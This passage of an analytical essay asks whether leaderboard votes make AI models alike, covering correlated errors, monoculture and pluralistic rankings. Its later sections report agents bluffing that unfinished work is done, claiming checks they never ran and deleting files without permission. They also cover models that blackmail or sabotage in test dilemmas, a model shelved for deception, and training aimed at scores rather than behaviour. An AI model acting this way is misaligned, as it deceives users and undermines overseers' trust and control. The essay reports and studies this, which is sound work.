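The episode is weaker evidence that models are becoming alike, because only one model changed. Such changes would lead to convergence only if other developers' users rewarded the same traits and those developers accepted the result. OpenAI accepted it for only a few days. Still, the update shows how quickly training on user approval can change a model's character. Pretraining data may explain why models compare time to a river, but a few adjustments to the rewards made a fairly balanced assistant flatter its users.

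### How much can the leaderboard explain?

Leaderboard votes probably do little to make models' ideas similar. Untuned models already lean toward many of the common answers, and instruction tuning brings out most of those tendencies. Arena votes also give developers little reason to favour one idea over another. If two models both name an oak, for example, a voter has no reason to prefer either. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to compare pairs of answers to open-ended requests, and these people often disagreed about which was better. Voters therefore seem to share a taste for length far more than for particular ideas.

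Leaderboards could still contribute to the similarity between models even when it appears before preference training. A developer can choose instruction-tuning examples because they resemble answers that win leaderboard battles, or copy a chatbot that became popular partly by winning them. The influence of votes would then show up during instruction tuning, or even in pretraining text. None of the studies can separate this indirect influence from the effects of learning from similar data.

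The finding that models' answers become alike early in training comes from metaphors and trees, and it doesn't necessarily apply to warmth, confidence or flattery, because ideas and style can change separately. In the stories that Karouzos and colleagues collected from the Think version of OLMo 3, wording became much more varied during training even as the stories became more alike. Fortier and colleagues noticed that models used more formatting, such as bold text, after the last stage of training, although their ideas had become uniform much earlier. Parikh states that the census doesn't measure tone or style.

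Approval also has its clearest effects on those traits, as GPT-4o and Meta's two versions of Llama 4 Maverick show. The leaderboard could be one of the reasons models sound alike, along with thumbs-up buttons, AI judges and the outputs of popular chatbots. To measure the leaderboard's effect, researchers could take instruction-tuned models from several developers and train one copy of each on arena votes and another on preferences from a different source. If the copies trained on arena votes ended up closer together in tone than the other copies, the votes themselves would be responsible.

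## What does similarity cost users, and can a leaderboard reward variety?

When models are similar, asking a second one is less useful because it may repeat the first one's mistakes. People with unusual tastes may also find no popular model that suits them. A leaderboard could reward variety by making sure every large group of voters has a model it likes near the top. Researchers have proposed a way to do this, but Arena and Scale AI have instead published separate rankings for different subjects or groups of people.

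### When models fail together

Researchers call it monoculture when many people or institutions rely on systems that behave alike. The word comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out every field of the same crop.

Suppose three models each get 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on about one question. Now suppose that all three get the same 50 questions wrong, and that each makes its other 50 errors at random. Each model is as accurate as before, but the number of questions all three get wrong has risen from about one to about 50.

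| Errors | Questions all three get wrong | Questions the majority gets wrong | Chance that a unanimous answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 28 | 0.1% |
| Half shared | 50 | 58 | 5.8% |
| Identical | 100 | 100 | 10% |

The last column matters most to someone who checks one chatbot against others. If the models' errors are independent, a unanimous answer is almost certainly right, but if half the errors are shared, it is wrong about once in 17 times. OpenRouter's traffic shows that people have spread their use over more models, but this protects them only if the models fail on different questions.

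A shared personality can do similar harm. If three models all tend to agree with their users, someone who asks all three about a bad business plan will hear three times that it is good and may mistake this for independent confirmation. A shared habit of using bullet points does much less harm.

### How often models share a wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied models on two leaderboards that use multiple-choice questions, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. When two models got the same question wrong, the researchers checked whether the models had chosen the same wrong answer.

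| Leaderboard | Models | Chose the same wrong answer | Expected from random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and two models could choose the same one independently. But this is unlikely to explain how often some pairs agreed. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

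More accurate models made more similar errors. On HELM, one standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model was associated with about 5 percentage points more agreement, while having the same developer was associated with only 2. On Hugging Face, the developer mattered more, with a difference of 7 points compared with about 1 for accuracy.

Users may still gain as models improve, even if the models' errors become more alike. If two models are both wrong on 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer to half of those, they share a wrong answer on 10% of all questions. If their successors are both wrong on 5% and give the same wrong answer to 80% of those, they share one on only 4%. But comparing the newer models' answers would reveal a smaller share of their remaining errors.

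These figures concern facts. When models give similar answers to open-ended requests, as in *Artificial Hivemind*, the cost is a narrower choice of ideas.

### Rejected everywhere

Much of the research on monoculture concerns hiring, where several employers can make the same mistake about the same applicant. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Picking on the Same Person* that widespread use of the same system could shut the same people out of every opportunity.

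Employers can lose too, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own algorithm or with a more accurate one that both can use. Sometimes each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two would hire better people overall if both used their own. When they share a ranking, the second firm takes the next person on the list, whereas its own algorithm may find someone the first firm's algorithm undervalued.

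People who all choose the leaderboard's top model may have a similar problem. Each gets a slightly better model, but as a group they lose the chance to catch one model's errors by using another.

Kim and colleagues tested these ideas in simulations, with 20 language models rating 60 real résumés. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the gap isn't necessarily all unfair.

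The results were less negative when the simulation included a fixed number of jobs. Firms were worst at hiring the best applicants when they all used the same model, and best at it when they used recent models from different companies. Those recent models made more similar errors than randomly chosen models did, but their accuracy made up for the lost variety. Successful applicants also got employers they liked better when all firms used one model, because the few who were selected had many offers to choose from.

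### Why the harm isn't inevitable

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that monoculture is less harmful than critics suppose. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper, so the two papers don't come from opposing groups of researchers.

They point out that if 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, 10 people will go without a job however many algorithms the firms use, though sharing an algorithm changes who those people are. Variety doesn't guarantee anyone a job. Even a candidate whom every algorithm ranks second could be left without one if each firm has a different favourite.

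This reply works because a candidate can take only one job, which forces firms with the same ranking to hire different people. Chatbots have no such limit, so a million users can receive the same bad advice at once. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that their defence is weaker without that limit, as in film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor. They expect competition to help, because viewers would stop watching ceremonies that only repeated earlier results. People who publish AI-written content have a similar reason to differ from their rivals, but someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has no reason to care whether other people got the same answer.

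Hedden and Raghavan also argue that one shared system can combine the knowledge of many. In their hiring simulations, a shared ranking that averaged every firm's estimates did slightly better than letting each firm use its own, and an ordinary shared ranking did worst. However, the simulations used estimates with independent errors, and the errors of real models are often correlated.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

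Economic theory gives some reassurance about the size of the loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much a hiring market can lose when firms choose their own sources of advice, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in such a market. Hedden and Raghavan describe a related result, that the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one firms reach by themselves. If everyone else relies on one source, a firm can profit by finding another.

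Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture is that it discourages exploration. In one simulation, people repeatedly chose between two options, always taking the one with the better record so far. If the better option happened to do badly early on, everyone stopped trying it and nobody discovered the mistake. Separate groups with separate records were collectively more likely to identify the better option, and Hedden and Raghavan prove that this holds whenever the process runs for long enough. However, a little experimentation or variety in people's tastes can solve the problem.

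A public leaderboard gives all developers the same record to learn from. If they all drop a terse or sceptical manner because early versions lost votes, voters will have no chance to show that they like a better version. Developers also run private tests, so the leaderboard isn't their only evidence, but this risk is a reason to value variety even when today's votes favour one style.

### Too alike compared with what?

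Claims that models agree too much need a standard for how much agreement to expect. Most of the excess agreement that Kim and colleagues reported disappears under the baseline from Jo and colleagues, which allows for question difficulty. It gives model *j* this chance of getting item *i* right:

P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ turns the result into a probability. Each answer option counts as a separate item, so the baseline also allows for tempting wrong answers. Only agreement beyond this baseline counts as monoculture.

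A more flexible baseline can explain more agreement, with no natural stopping point. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of shared successes and failures, some baseline with enough hidden factors makes the models look independent. The choice of models also matters, as their test on OpenAI's models alone showed.

This is a good reason to distrust any single figure for monoculture, but it hardly changes the harm to users. In the example with three models, the 50 questions that all of them get wrong may just be hard, but someone who asks all three still gets the same wrong answer three times.

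The baseline matters more when deciding what to do. If models share errors because they learned from the same flawed sources, developers could help by training them differently. If they share errors only because the questions are hard, more variety may not help much, and users need more accurate models or a reliable source to check answers against.

### What one ranking hides

Because their tastes differ, users can disagree about which model is best without anyone being wrong. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows how a single ranking can hide this disagreement, using an example with six models, *a* to *f*, and two electorates.

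The divided electorate has two camps. Sixty per cent of voters rank the models *a, b, c, d, e, f*, and the other 40% rank them in exactly the opposite order. The mixed electorate has ten equal groups with overlapping tastes, such as *a, b, c, f, d, e* and *c, d, a, f, b, e*. In both electorates, 60% of voters prefer the earlier letter in every possible pair. The Bradley–Terry model therefore produces the same scores, although a shortlist of the top three suits the two electorates very differently:

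| | Divided electorate | Mixed electorate |
|---|---|---|
| Order on the leaderboard | a, b, c, d, e, f | a, b, c, d, e, f |
| Voters whose favourite is in the top three | 60% | 100% |
| Voters who like the top three least of all | 40% | 0% |

Collecting more votes wouldn't reveal the difference, because the totals for each pair are identical. A leaderboard can only show that the people who like *f* also dislike *a*, *b* and *c* if it links several votes from the same person.

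Real voters do differ, though it is hard to say how much. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) found that models' ranks within demographic groups differed from their overall ranks by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people and ranked first among them. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also found substantial disagreement between groups of LMArena voters over which of two models was better. But when scores are close, a small difference in taste or luck can move a model several places, so the differences in rank don't prove that the groups want very different personalities.

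### Making room for minorities

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a rule from the theory of elections called local stability. A top *k* is stable unless more than 1/*k* of users prefer the same outside model to every model in it. In the divided electorate, 40% of users prefer *f* to all of *a*, *b* and *c*. That is more than a third, so the top three isn't stable. Replacing *c* with *f* makes it stable, because the list then includes every user's favourite. A stable ranking must pass this test for every *k*.

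To build a list of *k* models, their method starts with a batch that fills about half the places and suits as many users as possible. It sets aside the users who are reasonably satisfied, picks a batch half as large for the rest, and continues until the list is full. At most about a quarter of the unsatisfied users remain after each round. Because the unsatisfied group shrinks faster than the batches do, the possible complaints from successive rounds add up to a limited total:

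8/*k* + 4/*k* + 2/*k* + … = 16/*k*

So at most about 16/*k* of users will prefer any one missing model to the whole list. This guarantee is weak, since in a top 20 it still allows 80% of users to prefer the same missing model, and in a top ten it rules out nothing. The guarantee for a full ranking is at least four times weaker, so it rules out nothing for lists of 64 models or fewer.

The method did much better in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues took the 20 highest-scoring models and the 20 largest prompt categories in LMArena's 2025 data, then simulated voters whose tastes clustered around each category's ranking. When voters stayed close to those rankings, the Bradley–Terry top four and top five failed the stability test. With more varied voters, only the top five failed. With very varied voters, no list failed, because no large group wanted the same missing model. The new rankings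 passed at every length.

This shows that Arena's current method could leave out a sizeable group, but not that it has. The simulated voters differ by subject, and nobody knows whether real voters are similarly divided over warmth or bluntness.

The method would also be hard to run on Arena. It needs many comparisons from each user, roughly in proportion to the length of the list, and uses earlier votes to choose which models to show. In an older Chatbot Arena dataset, only 115 of 13,383 users had voted in at least 25 battles.

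If Arena could make it work, developers would have a much stronger reason to make their models different. A model that 40% of people love and everyone else dislikes comes last today, but it would be guaranteed a place in the top three. A near-copy of a listed model would have no such guarantee, because nobody would prefer it to the original.

Smaller groups would be guaranteed a model they like only further down the ranking. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 46% of voters dislike emojis and 9% prefer shorter answers. If these voters chose models on that basis alone, a perfectly stable ranking would guarantee a model without emojis in the top three, but a terse one only in the top 12. The model in third place would not necessarily be the third best, since most users might dislike it. Such a ranking would be more useful for finding models to try than for deciding which is best, and developers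 who want to advertise first place might ignore the lower places.

### Separate rankings for subjects and groups

Publishing several rankings is easier, and leaderboards already do it. Arena lets visitors filter its rankings by category, including prompts from experts and prompts related to particular occupations, but shows the overall ranking by default. In September 2026, Arena redesigned its overview page to show how models perform across categories. It has also added leaderboards for new kinds of work, such as its 3D leaderboard in November.

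Scale AI's leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, has separate rankings for different groups of voters as well as for different subjects. When it launched in September 2025, Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reported that it would rank models by voters' region, profession and age group. Scale AI also offers rankings by education and language, and says it can verify these details about its voters.

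An overall ranking can obscure models that excel in particular subjects. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 LMArena votes from 2025 by subject. The ranking for home maintenance nearly matched the overall one (a correlation above 0.93), but the correlation for data processing and analysis was only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics.

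The overall ranking depends heavily on what visitors ask. About 30% of the prompts were about software and AI. More than 1,000 were greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those battles. In another 205, visitors asked how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry".

Subject rankings give a developer more ways to be first, so they reward specialised abilities, but they do less to reward distinctive personalities. If voters prefer long, confident answers in every category, a developer gains most by using that style in all of them. Some subjects leave room for different styles. Voters favoured concision in professional emails, for example. When they chose between two correct answers to a mathematics problem, an AI labeller marked 50% of the winning answers as concise and 48% as elaborate.

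Separate rankings for different groups of users are more promising for personality, because people of different ages or professions may want to be addressed differently. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 100,000 battles on Scale AI's arena. Scale Labs reports that even for coding, software engineers and non-experts preferred different families of models. But a developer has a reason to serve a group only if doing well in that group's ranking brings customers or publicity. More rankings also give every developer more chances to come first in one of them by luck.

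### Letting users decide what counts

Jung and colleagues built a prototype that lets people make their own leaderboard. A user picks categories, looks at example prompts, and gives each category a weight. The ranking updates immediately and shows where each model is strong or weak. They tested it with ten people who had experience with AI models, enough to explore the design but too few to show that it leads to better choices.

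Suppose a model wins 70% of its mathematics battles and 45% of all others. Mathematics made up about 6% of the votes in the data, so the model would win about 46.5% of its battles overall and look mediocre. A tutor who gave mathematics half the weight would see a win rate of 57.5%. If many people chose their own weights, developers could no longer optimize for a single ranking, and a specialized model could reach the users it suits. But people who never changed the weights would still see the standard ranking.

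Users don't have to set the weights themselves. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025), whose developers include Arena's founders, trains a language model to read a prompt and produce a separate ranking for it. The method keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but lets each model's strength depend on the prompt. A service could use these rankings to send each request to the model ranked highest for it. That would reward developers for having the best model for some kind of prompt, even a rare one. But two people who type the same question get the same ranking, even if one wants sympathy and the other wants a blunt answer.

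*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) calculated a personal ranking for each of the 115 frequent voters mentioned above, using that person's own votes. On average, these rankings had a correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, and 0.43 with Elo ratings. The researchers conclude that overall rankings fail to reflect most people's preferences.

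There is too little data to support such a strong conclusion. These voters had entered an average of about 59 different prompts each, and there were 20 models, so each person saw each model only about six times. With so few battles, luck alone can change a win rate by 20 percentage points. The same votes also gave very different results under the two methods. A better test would split each person's votes in half and check whether the two halves produced similar rankings.

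With enough votes, personal rankings would give developers the strongest reason to serve unusual tastes, since a model could come first for some people without pleasing the majority. They could also make sycophancy worse, because each person's ranking would favour models that agree with them. The most successful model might be one that adapts its manner to each user, and developers could then all build the same kind of adaptable model, with no lasting personality of its own.

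## Can a developer still make its own alignment choices?

Developers can still make their own alignment choices, and their models differ widely, at least in how often they guess when they don't know an answer. Leaderboard voters do penalise some kinds of caution, but the penalty is small enough that a capable model can still rank well. Developers may be limited more by their training methods, because training a model to have a certain character doesn't reliably change how it behaves in unfamiliar situations.

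Alignment here means getting an AI model to behave as its developer intends, ideally in ways that are good for its users and everyone else. Votes often help with this, since voters like accurate answers and dislike pointless refusals, but they work against it when the right answer disappoints the voter.

### Where votes and good conduct conflict

A model loses some votes when it admits uncertainty and many when it refuses a request, even if the caution is justified. But caution isn't always justified, and Anthropic also counts needless refusal as a failure in its constitution, the written statement of how Claude should behave.

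Disagreeing with users can also lower a model's ranking, most clearly on Arena's leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running code, searching the web and editing files. Arena assigns models to sessions at random and compares how the sessions turn out, rather than asking users to vote. When the leaderboard launched in June 2026, its ranking averaged five signals. Three depended on users' reactions: whether they clicked approve or disapprove, whether they praised the agent more often than they complained, and whether they accepted its response to a correction.

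Suppose a user wrongly tells an agent that a spreadsheet formula is mistaken. The correction counts as a failure if the agent defends the formula and the user gives up, but as a success if the agent replaces the formula with a wrong one and the user is happy.

Arena found that when agents push back, they usually sound firm but give way under further pressure, a habit it calls "bluster". It also describes "bluffing", in which an agent presents unfinished work as complete. Users may praise an agent that bluffs successfully and complain about one that admits its work is unfinished. Arena observed both habits in the sessions it used to build its first agent ranking, so the ranking didn't cause them, but the ranking gives developers little reason to remove them.

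The conflict over brevity is milder. A padded answer wastes time and may obscure a warning, but few people would call it misaligned. Style control has also removed most of the reward for length from the default chat ranking.

### The argument that caution will erode

The worry about competition amounts to an argument in four steps:

1. A developer that makes its model more cautious loses places on the leaderboard.
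2. Losing places costs the developer money.
3. Developers will give up caution to avoid that cost.
4. All leading developers face the same pressure, so caution declines everywhere.

"Caution" here covers admitting uncertainty, refusing and disagreeing. The argument applies even if every developer would prefer all models to be cautious, because each could still be unwilling to be the first to make its model cautious.

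### How many places does caution cost?

The 2024 votes allow a rough estimate. If a developer trained its model to admit uncertainty more often, the model might sound less sure than its rival in an extra 10 of every 100 battles. Less confident answers won about 41% of the time, so the model would lose about one more battle per hundred, or 6 Arena points. One extra refusal per hundred battles would lower its score by 2 or 3 points.

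In early September 2026, 15 points separated first place from tenth, so a loss of 6 points could have dropped a model several places. But sounding unsure may lower a model's score by less than that. Fradkin and colleagues held accuracy and length fixed and found a weaker penalty for tentative wording, which would reduce the loss to about 2 points.

A developer can make up for such a loss with better answers. In that September ranking, IT之家 listed Anthropic models in the first three places for both chat and code. Anthropic trains its models for character as well as ability, so character training is compatible with a high rank. This doesn't rule out that caution lowers scores, because Anthropic's models aren't cautious in every respect and might have scored higher with less caution.

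In July 2026, Arena also launched a leaderboard that ranks models on the factual accuracy of their responses as well as on human preference. If it works as intended, models will gain less there from errors that sound convincing.

### What is a lost place worth?

A high rank brings publicity, but there is no good public estimate of how much money a place on the chat ranking is worth. OpenRouter's traffic suggests that customers don't insist on the top model, since models up to 150 points behind the leader account for most of the use.

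Many paying customers also care more about how well a model works than how well it chats. On 22 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which ranks agents on coding tasks, by 107 points. Its median task cost $33.11, compared with $8.60 for Claude Opus 5.5 in second place and $2.17 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in seventh. A company deciding whether the best coding agent is worth almost four times the price of the second-best is unlikely to care about 6 points on the chat ranking.

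Pleasing users still matters in coding, however. The index measures praise and the handling of corrections as well as task completion and reliability with command-line tools. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were only 4 points apart on task completion, so most of the leader's advantage probably came from the other measures. A developer that shifts its attention from chat to coding will therefore still compete partly for users' approval.

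The second step in the argument is therefore plausible, but it is weak when the change in chat ranking is small. It may be stronger for a new developer that needs a high rank to get noticed than for one with millions of customers.

### Written rules and character training

A developer that doesn't want votes to decide its model's character can write down the character it wants. In its Model Spec, OpenAI describes whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict, and asks the model to express uncertainty and avoid flattering users. Anthropic's constitution describes how Claude should act and explains why. Anthropic says it trains Claude to respond warmly and have good character, but thinks models behave in human-like ways largely by default.

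Such documents matter only if they change what models do. Developers can use them to write example answers or to judge a model's answers during training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, instead trained models on artificial documents that discussed the rules the models were supposed to follow. They did this after pretraining and before ordinary alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could still adopt different values, depending on which rules they had read about.

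Sun and colleagues made two companies' models almost indistinguishable by tuning both on the same conversations. But if Li and colleagues' result holds for the largest models, developers could train their models on many of the same examples and still give them different values, even if the models sounded alike.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how well character training carries over to new situations. They put older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training. The amounts below are in tokens:

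| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of a model resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the model also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with explanations | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Examples of a model advising users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

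The first set of examples showed the right behaviour in situations very like the test, but barely helped. Explaining the reasons for that behaviour helped far more. The advice examples used about 1/28 as much material as the largest set and worked just as well, even though the model was only advising a user who faced the dilemma.

Training on cases like the test reduced misbehaviour in the dilemmas but not in separate audits of other situations. Anthropic had used this kind of training for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. The model trained on advice did best in the separate audits.

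Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, so further training with rewards doesn't automatically erode a model's character. But the researchers didn't use arena votes as the reward, and they tested for serious misconduct, not tone or a willingness to say "I don't know".

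Preference data may be a poor guide to character. When the researchers chose training examples with the preference model that Anthropic used to score answers, it worked even worse than having a language model simply check that the AI hadn't misbehaved. They think the preference model of the time couldn't identify good behaviour in these dilemmas.

More recent experience is less encouraging. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some methods carry over better than others. But Lindsey was writing seven months after them, when Claude and other models had already attacked real people's systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

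It is also becoming harder to check whether character training has worked. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, which gives researchers less to inspect. A developer can therefore decide to make its model honest, accept any loss of votes, and still fail to produce an honest model.

A developer can combine votes with written standards. In October 2026, Arena described training image models with a reward that combined 5 million votes with written criteria. One of the models reached second place on the live leaderboard. An image model has little need to admit ignorance, so this is only an analogy, but it shows that a model trained partly on written criteria can still rank high.

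### How differently leading models handle ignorance

If competition had already forced developers into the same choices, their models should respond to ignorance in much the same way. They don't. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the tests that this independent firm runs, including AA-Omniscience, which measures factual knowledge. The firm calculates how often a model guesses on questions it fails to answer correctly:

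guessing rate = wrong answers / (all questions − correct answers)

Artificial Analysis published results for four leading models in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026):

| Model | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

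Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, a model with a guessing rate of 59% gives about 24 wrong answers, while one with a rate of 4% gives about 2. Someone who can't check the answers would be much safer with the second model.

The models' agent scores are much closer. On Arena's coding ranking, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1313 at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1291 at high effort. Coding is a different skill from recalling facts, but the two companies compete closely in it and still sell models that behave very differently on questions they can't answer correctly.

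We can't tell from these figures whether the developers chose the differences, since a company might intend its model to admit ignorance and fail to train it to do so. We also can't tell whether guessing has become more common, because the figures come from a single season. But they are hard to reconcile with the claim that competition has already removed this kind of caution everywhere.

Differences also appear in broader tests. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of human control. It found a general alignment factor, meaning that models which did well on some behaviours tended to do well on others. The paper compares this factor to general intelligence in people.

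The general factor complicates the idea that each developer makes its own alignment choices. If one company chose honesty and another chose obedience, their models should have different strengths. A general factor suggests that much of the variation is instead between better and worse behaviour by the same standard. Less variation of that kind would be good, provided that the worse models improved.

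### Has anyone given up rank for a trait?

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case of a developer putting alignment ahead of a release. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

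OpenAI shelved a model and went without a new top model for at least several weeks, until it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it said its stricter requirements were slowing releases. The delay counts against the idea that developers always give in to commercial pressure. It is weaker evidence that they can resist pressure from leaderboard votes, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the shelved model would have ranked, and customers have their own reasons to avoid an agent that deceives them or exceeds its authority.

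The replacement is the model that guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. OpenAI stopped a launch over deception, but its standards evidently allow a lot of guessing. A developer can resist competitive pressure on one trait while following it, or neglecting the problem, on another.

Other cases are more ambiguous. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update even though users had liked it in a trial, but only after launching it publicly. GPT-5 wrote more plainly than GPT-4o when plain formatting still seemed to lose votes, but OpenAI may have expected better answers to win those votes back. Claude 3 Opus rose six places in 2024 when LMSYS corrected for style, but there is no sign that Anthropic had knowingly accepted a lower rank.

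A developer would clearly be making its own alignment choice if it tested two versions of a model, published both scores and released the less popular one for a stated reason. Such cases are hard to find, but developers don't publish most of their private test scores, so they may often make this choice without anyone noticing.

Developers probably don't all give the LMArena ranking the same weight. Surge AI, which sells human-rated training data, argues that voters reward flattery and heavy formatting. It quotes a view that developers' teams "have placed different amounts of internal focus" on LMArena scores. Surge AI has a commercial interest in criticising crowd votes, but the claim about internal focus fits the differences in how models behave.

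### A public ranking for alignment

A ranking of good conduct might offset any pressure that other rankings put on developers to neglect it. On 8 October 2026, Arena introduced its Alignment Index, which compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions with real users. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers. Arena found that alignment was improving across model generations, but that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they hadn't.

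This is some evidence against erosion, at least for agents. It also lets developers benefit from good conduct that users may not notice. Users can't reward an agent for telling the truth about a check unless they know whether the check took place, but an evaluator with a record of the session can find out. Companies choosing an agent to work on their files have an obvious reason to look at such a ranking.

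A model can also score high on alignment without placing first on other rankings. GPT-6.1 Sol was 13th on the coding ranking in November, even at its highest effort setting, while Opus 5.5 was second. A developer that falls behind on coding could still advertise its models as trustworthy.

But a shared ranking needs a shared definition of alignment, and definitions differ. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* includes a separate index based partly on the requirements of the European Union's AI Act. Newer models don't always score higher on it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73 out of 100 and Gemini 3 Flash 67, while DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 73 and V4 Pro 70. The two indexes cover different models and situations, so both may be accurate. A developer that tried to raise its score on one could still neglect things the other measures.

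Developers could also train models to rank well instead of to behave well. Kutasov and colleagues found this risk when they trained Claude on dilemmas resembling their test, which improved its score but not its wider behaviour. An index drawn from real sessions is harder to train for than a fixed set of dilemmas, but developers who know which failures count can still train against those failures alone.

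Any index that relied on AI judges would also risk favouring the judges' own responses. Arena reported in September 2026 that language models acting as judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than humans did. If one company's model judged alignment, competitors could gain by imitating that company's idea of good behaviour.

How much this matters depends on what the index measures. Few people think an agent should be allowed to delete files without permission, so a common standard on that would remove almost no worthwhile variety. A common standard for how often a model should refuse or how firmly it should argue would impose much more on developers and users who disagree with it.

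### Which traits should all models share?

The case for common standards is strongest when users can't see the harm or when it falls on someone else. Users who find a chatbot too chatty can switch to another, but they can't easily tell when it has invented a source or skipped a safety check. Competition won't reliably correct faults that users can't detect, and a developer that corrects them alone may lose votes to rivals that don't. A common minimum standard would protect careful developers from that disadvantage.

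On this view, every model should be honest about what it knows and what it has done. Warmth, humour, length and formality can vary, because people want different things and can judge these traits for themselves.

The case for a shorter list of common traits is that a shared standard can be wrong. If every developer trains its models to be equally reluctant to discuss a medical question, a person wrongly refused by one model has no other to turn to. Different approaches also let people find out which works better, so Hedden and Raghavan's concern about lost exploration applies to alignment as much as to style.

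Even honesty leaves room for choice. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong answer costs *c*, and saying "I don't know" is worth nothing. A model that is right with probability *p* should answer when:

p > c / (1 + c)

Two developers who both value honesty could still set different thresholds for how sure a model must be before it answers, because they have different users in mind. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, as it might for a drug dose, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. Someone trying to remember a film's title might be happy with a guess the model is only 20% sure of.

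A model still shouldn't present a guess as a fact. If it answers at 20% confidence, it can say that it is guessing, and the user can decide what to do with the answer. Developers could agree that a model should disclose its guesses and still disagree about how readily it should guess.

Similarly, when a user makes a false claim, a model shouldn't pretend to accept it, but it can correct the user bluntly or gently, and it can stop after one objection or keep arguing.

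Letting each developer set its own rules is harder to justify for refusals. Someone who wants help with a dangerous request needs only one model that will give it, so differences between developers weaken the protection that the stricter ones provide. This favours common rules for the most serious harms. For an explicit story or a question about recreational drugs, the harm is smaller and people's values differ more, so there is a better case for letting developers set their own rules and users switch between models.
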